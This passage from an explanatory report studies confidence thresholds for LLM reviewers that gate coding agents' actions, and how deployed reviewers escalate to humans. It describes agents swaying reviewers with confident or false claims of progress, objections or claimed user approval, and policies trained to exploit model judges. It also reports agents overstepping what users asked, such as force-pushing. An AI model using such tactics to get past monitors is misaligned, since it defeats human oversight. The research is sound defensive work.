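| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The share of decisions to answer rose by 48 percentage points between the bare question and the full panel, but the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose by only 3 points, from 4.7 to 7.7.

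A second experiment tested whether the panel's figures had to be true to make the models answer more often. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% of the time with a full panel of real figures. When Aggarwal replaced every figure on the full panel with one from another date, the models still answered 36.8% of the time. Nearly all of the increase came from three Anthropic models, which answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% of the time with either full panel. Four of the other models never answered, and three almost always did.

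Aggarwal tested agents deciding whether to act, not reviewers judging another model's actions. The agents also stated a probability about the market, whereas a reviewer states its confidence in its own verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an authoritative-looking log or table would raise a reviewer's confidence in "allow".

With the full panel, a rule that escalated any prediction with less than 65% confidence would still have stopped about 86% of the answers. Only 7.5% of decisions were answers with a probability at least 15 points from 50%. The panel changed the models' willingness to act much more than their stated certainty, which is a reason to have software compare the stated probability with a threshold instead of letting the model decide when to ask for help. These probabilities were still poor forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.346 for whether the predicted event happened,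 which is worse than guessing.

Asking about the evidence first helped. When the prompt told models to classify, before they acted, whether the question was knowable, the share of answers fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough left it at 47.6%. An operator could similarly start by asking a reviewer whether anything in the record establishes that the user meant the remote branches, and then ask for a verdict, but Aggarwal did not test this on reviewers.

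### When the agent argues for its action

The closest test of whether an agent's justifications can sway a reviewer comes from web browsing. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), nine models were given agents' actions, screenshots and written reasoning, and judged whether the agents had completed tasks such as booking a hotel. The researchers changed only the reasoning. When they made its tone more confident or more careful without adding claims, the share of failed runs that judges approved typically rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding false claims of progress raised it more, by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges. A judge's performance on the original runs was a poor predictor of how much the edits would affect its judgments.

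All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and they assessed whether a task succeeded, not whether an action was safe. The study also counted changed verdicts without measuring confidence. Some of the new approvals might have fallen below a confidence threshold and gone to a person. But the count also leaves out failed runs that a judge had already approved with some doubt and now approved more confidently.

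An agent can also argue against a refusal if the system returns the refusal to it and lets the same reviewer read its reply. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how nine frontier models respond to objections when they judge text for safety, toxicity and other qualities. Under scripted objections, the models changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts, and most changes were away from the correct answer. The researchers selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates for routine actions are probably lower. After a single objection, GPT-5 changed its verdict 32% of the time on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%.

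These results show another weakness in using repeated samples to measure confidence. Asking again, adding random characters to the prompt or reversing the order of two arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest on these tests, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained objections. Ten identical "allow" verdicts may therefore show that sampling adds little noise, but they don't show that the verdict would stay the same if the reviewed agent argued against it. Agreement among different models was a better inexpensive sign of which verdicts would hold, though models that share a blind spot will also agree.

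Whether an argument persuades the reviewer also depends on how it is presented. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models a counterargument to their own answer, either as a user's reply or side by side with the original for comparison. The models accepted it more often when it came as a reply. They also accepted it more often when it included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. An operator who lets an agent appeal should therefore send the case to a fresh reviewer as a single item, instead of continuing the conversation in which the first reviewer refused.

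### Training that rewards approval

When a task has no automatic check, developers sometimes use a model judge to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. If the reward is the judge's confidence, training directly increases the number that is compared with a threshold to decide which actions a human must review.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems in this way. Wang asked the judge whether each answer was correct and computed the reward from its probabilities for the tokens "Yes" and "No". Before training, Wang fixed a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed, then tracked how many wrong answers passed it during training. The table gives the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The later figures for wrong answers are from steps 101 to 150, and the later accuracy figures are from step 150.

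| Judge | Wrong answers above the threshold | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The threshold separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well at the start, but within 150 steps it accepted about half or more of the wrong answers. The wrong answers looked ordinary. In one, the only error was the final sum, given as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it with a score of 0.82.

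Accepted answers also became less reliable overall. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of answers to new problems before training and 91% afterwards. Even if it accepted every correct answer, at least 42% of the accepted answers were wrong before training and at least 73% afterwards. An operator who had measured selective risk before training would not have seen this problem in the scores, because they were improving.

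The flat accuracy in the last row may be due to the model's small size rather than the judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 0.5-billion-parameter model still showed no clear improvement, while a model three times its size gained 5.4 percentage points. This comparison doesn't affect the finding that confidently accepted errors rose.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern with larger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The reward was the share of eight sampled judge verdicts that favoured the model, the same quantity as confidence from repeated samples. As training went on, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak and the judge's verdicts became less closely tied to correctness.

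Adding a critic slowed this down. Kenton and colleagues had the model also argue against each solution before the judge voted. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But the critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it won almost every case by writing more, so the researchers limited its arguments to 150 words or fewer.

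Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a judge's accuracy on normal cases did not indicate whether a policy trained against it would learn to exploit it, and that exploitation appeared only on problems that were hard for the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report that policies trained against a reasoning judge can learn to produce text that stronger judges not used in training also approve.

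An operator who never uses the reviewer's verdicts to improve the agent mostly avoids this pressure. A milder form returns if the operator keeps whichever agent version or prompt gets the fewest refusals. A lower refusal rate could then mean that the actions are safer or that they just look better to the reviewer, and the operator needs newly labelled actions to find out which.

### Judging what the agent did

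The main defence is to keep what the agent says about its actions away from the reviewer. In the design Anthropic described for Claude Code, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the executable part of each tool call. Software removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of its commands and the output of its tools. Anthropic explains that an agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. Removing tool output also keeps out instructions that someone may have planted in a file or web page.

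Anthropic compared this input with two alternatives on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and exposes the reviewer to less of the agent's framing. The reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests. Anthropic gives no figures for these differences, and with 52 cases, a few changed verdicts could account for them. The comparison also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

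Removing the agent's reasoning can also cause judges to miss successful runs. In *Gaming the Judge*, it lowered the share they recognized by up to 13 percentage points. The type of action probably explains part of the difference from Anthropic's result. A shell command shows most of what it will do, whereas a click on a numbered button means little without an explanation. Withholding the agent's prose from a reviewer of web actions could therefore send many more harmless actions to a person.

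The alternatives to removal were only partly effective. When the agent's reasoning contained false claims of progress, warning GPT-4o not to trust it cut the increase in wrongly approved failures from 27 points to 18. A majority vote over more samples also helped somewhat. But across judges, the measures that reduced wrong approvals also led to more rejections of real successes. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these measures mostly made the judges stricter without making them better at telling success from failure. An operator could get much the same result by raising the threshold.

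Seeing the actions matters more than having instructions to check them. *trajectory-judge* (2026) told a judge to check an agent's steps, but showed it the steps in one condition and only the final reply in the other. When faults left the final reply unchanged, the judge distinguished every faulty run from its clean counterpart with the steps visible, but none with only the reply, because its input was identical for both runs.

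A reviewer that reads an agent's reasoning as text can miss a useful warning in it. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe on the agent's activations during its reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.93 whether the agent would leak a secret. Two models that read the same reasoning as text scored 0.60 and 0.36. Withholding the reasoning from those two models would have done little harm, although a better reader might have used it.

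The main information the reviewer loses in Anthropic's design is where things came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. In the branch example, the reviewer wouldn't see the output of an earlier command, which might show that a colleague committed to one of the branches yesterday. It would also see a user's "yes, go ahead" without the agent's question.

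The agent's words can still reach the reviewer when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so a reviewer monitoring the second agent would mistake them for the user's request. Anthropic therefore also runs the reviewer when the first agent hands over the work, while the original request is still visible.

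The operator's software could supply some of the lost context instead of the agent. Before a deletion, it could look up who last changed each branch and when, and pass those facts to the reviewer in a fixed format. The reviewer would then have a reason to doubt the deletion regardless of how the agent describes it.

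## How much depends on where the threshold is set

No matter how the reviewer produces its score, the operator has to choose a cut-off. Two operators using the same reviewer can miss very different numbers of harmful actions solely because they chose different cut-offs.

### Ten thousand actions, twenty of them harmful

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the reviewer would allow them all. The reviewer also gives each action a suspicion score, where a higher score means less confidence in "allow". The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless actions and 2 for harmful ones. This gives an AUROC of about 0.92, which is higher than most that researchers have measured for real reviewers.

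| Threshold | Harmless actions sent to a person | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Review time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 227 | 10 | 10 | 8 hours |
| 1.5 | 667 | 14 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 1.0 | 1,583 | 17 | 3 | 53 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 sends the person about 115 more harmless actions for each extra harmful one. Lowering it further to 1.0 sends about 300 for each. An operator can also check actions in stages rather than rely on a single threshold. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, starts with a quick check that flags too much, then looks again at what it flagged.

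The right threshold depends on the stakes. In this example, an action with a score of s has odds of being harmful of

(20 / 9,980) × e^(2s − 2).

The branch deletion could have caused a loss of 1,000 minutes, so a check was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 0.22%, which corresponds here to a score of about 1.05. If the possible loss were only 100 minutes, the cut-off would be 2.2%, or a score of about 2.2. With a single threshold of 1.5, humans would therefore check too few actions with a possible loss of 1,000 minutes and too many with a possible loss of 100.

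Selective risk changes little in absolute terms when the threshold moves. It is 0.10% at a threshold of 2.0 and 0.04% at 1.0, and it would be only 0.2% with no review.

### How many checked actions a guarantee takes

To show that an error rate is low, an operator needs enough checked cases to rule out luck. If 1% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a random sample of n of them contains no errors with probability 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 checked cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error, or about 100 hours of work at two minutes per case. For the 1% limit, the requirement rises to 473 cases if the sample contains one error and 628 if it contains two.

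A sample of this size can be too small to confirm a useful error limit. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for two small models that choose among fixed options. With 60 to 350 accepted cases, they could confirm an error rate below 5% only if the observed rate was below about 2% to 3%. In five of six runs, their main method found no acceptable threshold at the 5% limit and withheld every answer. In one of those five, fixed-sequence testing stopped when the strictest threshold failed, although looser ones would have passed.

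The problem is much worse when harm is rare, because most checked actions are harmless. In the queue example, a random sample of 299 actions includes 0.6 harmful ones on average, and 55% of such samples include none. A reviewer that allows every action would make no errors on those samples.

To show with 95% confidence that the reviewer lets through fewer than 5% of harmful actions, the operator must test it on 59 harmful actions, and it must catch them all. If 20 in 10,000 actions are harmful, the operator would have to check about 29,500 randomly sampled actions to find 59 harmful ones, which would take nearly 1,000 hours. Planting harmful actions would take less time, but the reviewer may catch them more easily than an agent's own mistakes, as the tool-call tests by Zhao and colleagues suggested.

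### A threshold of 0.9 in practice

In the most detailed study of a confidence threshold for an LLM judge, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), low-confidence items go to a stronger model, not a person. The first judge is JEV, a hosted model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Its confidence is the probability of the answer it picks. If that reaches the threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-6 judges the item without seeing JEV's output, and its verdict replaces JEV's. GPT-6 cost 277 times as much as JEV per judgment, so the aim was to match GPT-6's accuracy while calling it less often.

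Li and colleagues tested the judge on finished texts and did not test agent actions or human review. The judge evaluated answer pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, and checked single answers from HaluEval against supplied evidence.

They first counted the errors each judge made with a confidence of at least 0.9, which a threshold of 0.9 would miss.

| Judge | Share of its errors at 0.9 or above: RewardBench, JudgeBench | Error rate at 0.9 or above: RewardBench, JudgeBench |
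|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21%, 12% | 2.1%, 6.5% |
| GPT-6 | 41%, 25% | 3.5%, 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53%, 68% | 3.3%, 10.1% |

A threshold of 0.9 would therefore catch most of JEV's errors on JudgeBench but miss two thirds of Gemini's. JEV's shares are low partly because only 39% of its JudgeBench verdicts reached 0.9, compared with 85% for each of the others. JEV's JudgeBench verdicts at that confidence were three times as likely to be wrong as GPT-6's. An operator needs the first column to know how many mistakes a threshold catches, and the second to know how often an unchecked verdict is wrong.

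GPT-6, the stronger model, would not have caught most of the errors JEV made when it was most confident. JEV reported a confidence of 1 on 2,332 items across the three benchmarks, and about 51 of those answers (2.2%) were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels. GPT-6 was right or wrong together with JEV on all but two of the 2,332 items. Some of the 51 apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels, especially on HaluEval. The rest are the shared errors that sceptics worry about, and they would count as acceptable in a system designed only to match GPT-6.

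### One threshold, three benchmarks

Li and colleagues then tried a range of thresholds on all 4,850 items. They had JEV judge each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities.

| Benchmark | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated at 0.9 | Share escalated to stay within half a point of GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.9% | 92.5% | 25% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 87.3% | 88.4% | 17% | 11% |
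| JudgeBench | 81.0% | 93.1% | 65% | 90% |

On RewardBench, JEV was sufficient on its own. On HaluEval, a threshold of 0.8 was enough, but on JudgeBench it had to be 0.99, and GPT-6 judged nearly all the cases. The judge, the prompt and the meaning of the confidence score were the same throughout, so the right threshold depends on the task as well as on the reviewer.

These figures use thresholds chosen on the same items that Li and colleagues scored. For a fairer test, they fixed the thresholds in advance on 96 labelled pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. They chose the loosest threshold at which the cascade (JEV followed by the stronger model) was no more than two points less accurate than the stronger model alone. With GPT-6 as the stronger model, that threshold was 0.9.

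On 1,610 new pairs, that threshold escalated 31.5% of the pairs, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. The cascade was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6, at 41% of GPT-6's cost. It could do better than GPT-6 because JEV and GPT-6 often erred on different pairs. The gain came from RewardBench, which supplied 83% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, the cascade was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6, which could be due to chance.

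The same rule failed when the stronger model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule set a threshold of 0.7, which had passed on the 96 labelled pairs. On the new JudgeBench pairs, the cascade lost 4.8 points of accuracy, more than twice the allowed loss. Across all 1,610 pairs, the loss was 0.1 points because a gain on RewardBench offset the loss on JudgeBench. An operator who tests one threshold on a mixture of file edits and deployments could miss a similar loss on the deployments, since the edits would dominate the average.

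### Choosing the threshold with a margin

Like choosing a threshold by its observed error rate, this rule leaves no margin for chance. When Li and colleagues repeated the selection on random samples of their pairs, the chosen threshold lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of samples, and more labels didn't help. Their remedy subtracts such a margin. For n labelled items with an average accuracy difference of d and a standard deviation of s, the threshold passes only if

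d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02.

In one set of 100 labelled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 led to wrong answers on two pairs that the stronger model would have got right. The average difference was −2.0 points, which the first rule accepts, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the new rule raised the threshold to 0.95. In the simulation, using this rule with about 100 labels cut the chance of losing more than two points to about 5%. Setting separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench cut it to 0.6%.

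The margin disappears when the sample contains no differences, because s is then zero. This happened at both thresholds set by the rule for the live test described next. A cascade that loses an average of two pairs in every hundred has a 13% chance of losing none in a sample of 100, so although the rule is a sensible precaution, 100 labels can't rule out such a loss with 95% confidence. An exact test would need 149 labelled pairs without a loss to do that.

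The live test used two new sets of questions on which JEV was weak. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, using 100 labelled pairs from each set. On 570 further pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. The cascade also scored 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of GPT-6's cost. About 7% of JEV's errors had confidence above the thresholds, so they were not escalated.

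When the first judge was weak, the procedure sent more cases to the second judge, as it should. This reduces the savings when the second judge is a model. If the second judge were a person and 74% of 10,000 agent actions were sent on, that person would have 7,400 to check.

### Errors that no threshold separates

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. RM-Bench presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. When the right answer was the more elaborate one, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of the pairs it judged with a confidence of at least 0.9. That error rate rose to 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, and AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.764. With a threshold of 0.99, the cascade still matched GPT-6 on the pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, but it had to escalate 76% of them. The result fits the concern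 about agents that explain themselves well.

On another task, confidence was no use at any threshold. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether 200 free-form responses contained false claims, but gave them no source to check against. JEV agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet its average confidence was 0.91 and its AUROC was 0.498. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were also near chance and even more confident, so escalating to either would have barely helped.

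*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a narrower version of this problem in a panel of judges that decided whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. The judges could answer that the evidence did neither, but they sometimes wrongly picked a side. Their average confidence was 0.902 in 28 such errors and 0.933 in correct one-sided verdicts. Although the panel was well calibrated on ordinary cases, no threshold in the tested range removed the errors without removing correct verdicts. According to the paper, this was because confidence measured how strongly the judges favoured one side, not whether the evidence justified choosing a side.

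### What moves the scores after the test

A threshold that works today can fail later if the scores shift. In the queue example, if every score rises by 0.5, the order of the actions stays the same, but a threshold of 1.5 flags about 1,600 actions instead of 680. If every score falls by 0.5, the same threshold flags about 237 actions and catches 10 harmful ones instead of 14.

Updating the reviewer can change which actions a fixed threshold sends to a human. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of the same models score research proposals with the same prompt. The scores measured quality rather than confidence, but the same problem affects any score compared with a fixed cut-off. On about 300 proposals, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions' scores fell on different sides of the cut-off for 33% of the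 proposals. Recalibration on 48 reference proposals reduced that to 19%.

Recalibration can't undo a change in how proposals are ranked. The next table shows how much of the top-scoring 30% of proposals changed with each update, and how much larger that change was than the change between two runs of the same version.

| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed | Excess over repeating the same version |
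|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Too small to be sure of | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 standard deviations more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

After its update, Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone who read only the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. Much of the 59% turnover would have happened without the update, because the old version's ranking changed considerably between runs. The scores didn't bunch together this way when the same versions judged code, so an operator has to test an update on the work the reviewer will do.

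Detecting such a shift takes few cases. An operator can keep a fixed set of past items and have the new version score them before it goes live. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that 20 fixed essays were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change took about 100. Correcting the shift is harder. For the harshest of the cheaper judges, recalibration on 100 essays still left 26% of all essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls on reference items before a switch to check whether the scores have collapsed, whether their order has changed, and whether the average has moved. Only a change in the average is safe to fix by recalibration.

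The wording of the reviewer's rules can matter more than the threshold. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, had models like JEV score agent actions against 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. If any score reached 0.5, the software interrupted the agent. Beno kept that threshold and changed only the text of the rules, replacing one-sentence definitions with definitions that included examples and counterexamples. With a later version of JEV, the change raised the share of violations caught from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Changing the threshold alone could not have improved both, because lowering it to catch more violations never reduces the number of harmless actions interrupted.

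Beno's company sells a product of this kind, and language models wrote the 2,643 test actions and their labels. The examples also included distinctions that were in the labelling rules but not in the short definitions, so part of the gain came from telling the reviewer what the labellers had counted as a violation. Operators can still benefit from doing the same. On 16 kinds of task written later, needless interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. For a weaker model, Clef Flash, they rose from 3 to 7, so the threshold needs to be tested again when the wording changes.

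A reviewer's confidence can also depend on the form of the answer. When Li and colleagues asked JEV the same question as a choice between two labels and as a yes-or-no question, its probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. A drop of that size would move "allow, 0.92" below a threshold of 0.90. The form of the input can have a larger effect. *Parallax* (2026) describes a classifier trained to spot malicious instructions in text. When it was given agent actions instead, such as writing a file or sending an email, it marked 14 of 50 legitimate ones as attacks, each with a confidence of 1.00.

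Thresholds that passed a statistical test can fail on new kinds of work. Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds for a 10% error limit on nine changed datasets, three times each. When the score was the probability of the chosen answer, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests, and its average error rate was 16%. When the score also used the number of options and the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up, it exceeded the limit in 5. The larger model exceeded the limit in 5 tests with the first score and 3 with the second. On two of the datasets, even the 5% of decisions that the smaller model was surest of were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much.

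*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that a judge's ranking of cases can hold up after a change of task even when its probabilities become unusable. In that case, new labels are enough to reset the threshold.

### A fixed number of checks

An operator can fix the number of checks instead of the threshold and use them on the least certain actions. The next table compares a threshold of 1.5 in the queue example with a fixed 680 checks, the number that threshold requires at the start.

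| Change in scores | Threshold of 1.5: checks | Threshold of 1.5: harmful actions caught | Budget of 680 checks: harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 680 | 14 | 14 |
| All rise by 0.5 | 1,600 | 17 | 14 |
| All fall by 0.5 | 237 | 10 | 14 |
| Only those of harmful actions fall by 0.5 | 677 | 10 | 10 |

The review budget depends only on how the actions rank, so it is unaffected when all scores move together. Both the budget and the threshold fail when harmful actions look more like harmless ones, as they would if a new agent argued well for its questionable actions. The budget also fails if an update reorders the actions or gives most of them the same score.

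An agent's actions arrive one at a time, so the operator can't wait for the full day's list and then pick the least certain. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a practical method of setting the cut-off from the scores of recent harmless activity, so that it flags only as much as people can review. This works because misuse is rare and nearly everything flagged is harmless. The method needs no examples of harm, but the operator has to recalculate the cut-off whenever the scores shift. It fails when too many harmless cases tie for the highest suspicion score. If 5% of them tie and people can review only 2%, every cut-off flags either too many cases or none.

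The budget should also reflect how many actions a person can review carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a human reviewer who is fully reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. On 125 difficult agent actions, with a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything. At the best setting, which escalated 72% of actions, 22% got through.

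If the person in the queue example tires in the same way and sees the flagged actions in random order, thresholds of 1.5 and 2.0 each stop about 4 harmful actions. A threshold of 2.5, which flags only 68 actions, stops about 6. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the exact optimum means little. If the person could instead review the most suspicious actions first, the extra flags at the end of the queue would not make the earlier reviews worse.

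### Random checks of confident approvals

Thresholds and budgets never send a person an action that the reviewer confidently allowed. A team that checks only escalated actions can therefore learn how often escalation was justified, but not how often confident approvals were wrong. Of the three approaches, only random checks of confident approvals measure that error rate.

Random checks work well when errors are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether an organisation's staff understand AI-produced research, with some of the tests assigned at random so that trends are meaningful. If a quarter of such tests would fail, 17 are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one confident approval in a thousand is harmful, it takes 4,603 checks to have the same chance of finding at least one harmful approval.

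In the last row of the table above, about 10 harmful actions remain among the 9,323 that nobody checks. Checking 300 of those 9,323 at random would have a 28% chance of finding at least one. Before the scores changed, when 6 harmful actions remained, the chance was 18%, so one round of checks could not show whether 6 or 10 remained.

Sampling some kinds of action more heavily makes rare harm easier to find. If all 10 missed actions were among 500 deletions and deployments, 300 random checks within that group would almost certainly find at least one. The operator has to know in advance which kinds of action can do serious damage, but doesn't need a confidence score for that.

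A second reviewer can also help identify confident approvals worth checking. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a trial in which a new reviewer silently judged 30,204 live agent calls alongside an older rule-based system. It flagged 157 that the older system had allowed. The developer checked a sample and judged the flags correct, but knew the new reviewer's verdict beforehand. If all 157 flags were correct, random checks would have found one for every 192 calls examined, on average. Comparing the two systems took far less human work but could not reveal errors that both made.

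A team can make some of its checks random without missing many more harmful actions. If it moves 80 of its 680 checks from the least certain actions to randomly chosen confident approvals, it catches on average about 0.5 fewer harmful actions per 10,000 actions. If four rounds of this, or 320 random checks, turned up no errors, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of confident approvals are wrong. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong would take 38 rounds without an error, and the team would have to start counting again whenever a new agent, prompt or reviewer version changed the scores.

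## What deployed action reviewers do and what a person adds

Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor all run a reviewer on real agent actions. By their makers' accounts, they involve a person for certain kinds of action or after the reviewer has refused something. None of these accounts describes a rule that sends an action to a person because the reviewer is unsure.

### Claude Code's two-stage reviewer

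Most actions in Claude Code's auto mode never reach the reviewer. The software first applies the user's rules, which can allow a type of command, forbid it or require the user's approval each time. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project. The reviewer gets the rest, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The reviewer's first stage writes a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under an instruction to err towards blocking. A "no" lets the action run. After a "yes", the reviewer reads the same input again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

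| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces needless blocks but increases misses. On the 52 real cases, 17% is about nine actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

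When the two stages disagree, Anthropic lets the second one decide. An operator could instead treat the disagreement as a sign of low confidence and show those actions to a person. At these rates, the person would see about 810 of every 10,000 harmless actions, along with the roughly 10% of dangerous actions that the second stage releases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The user had asked for work on the pull request but hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. A user could have settled any of these cases by answering one question. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt but found no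 change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It doesn't report how confident the reviewer was in these cases.

According to Anthropic's current configuration guide, some blocks are absolute. The built-in one covers sending data to places outside the user's control. To run an action under an absolute block, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can override other blocks with a message that describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

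According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action shown. In unattended runs there is nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent continues. This fallback depends on the number of blocks, not on the reviewer's confidence, so an agent whose harmful actions all get a confident "allow" never triggers it.

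### Codex's Auto-review

Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach. Auto-review judges only the actions that need to leave the sandbox, which were 720 of 10,000 in the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues. The user heard about only 3 of these, but would have had to answer all 720 requests under manual approval.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions it should have in synthetic cases where agents did more than their users wanted. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included categories such as deleting or altering data. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This suggests it rarely interferes with users'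 work, but is weak evidence of safety if the users weren't reading the requests closely.

OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say it offers no guarantee of security. It also isn't meant to stop a model that hides its aims, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

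According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer returns a decision and a reason. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one more attempt, but the reviewer reviews it again and can still deny it.

The early version of this reviewer compared a risk score with a cut-off of 80. A later release, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, assigns each action one category for how far the user authorized it and another for how much harm it could do. In one test, the researchers' requests stated exactly which objects the agent could change, and Codex judged 84 actions that broke those limits. It rated authorization as low for 76 of them. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved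 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

In those 16 cases, the reviewer had already identified the problem. An operator could catch them by asking the user about every action rated low authorization and medium risk, which would have meant 30 questions here. This rule uses the two ratings and doesn't need a confidence score.

### Cursor and an in-house version

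Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides, because a command such as "python script.py" doesn't show what the script does. It returns "allow" or "block" with an explanation, and after a block the agent usually tries something safer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user.

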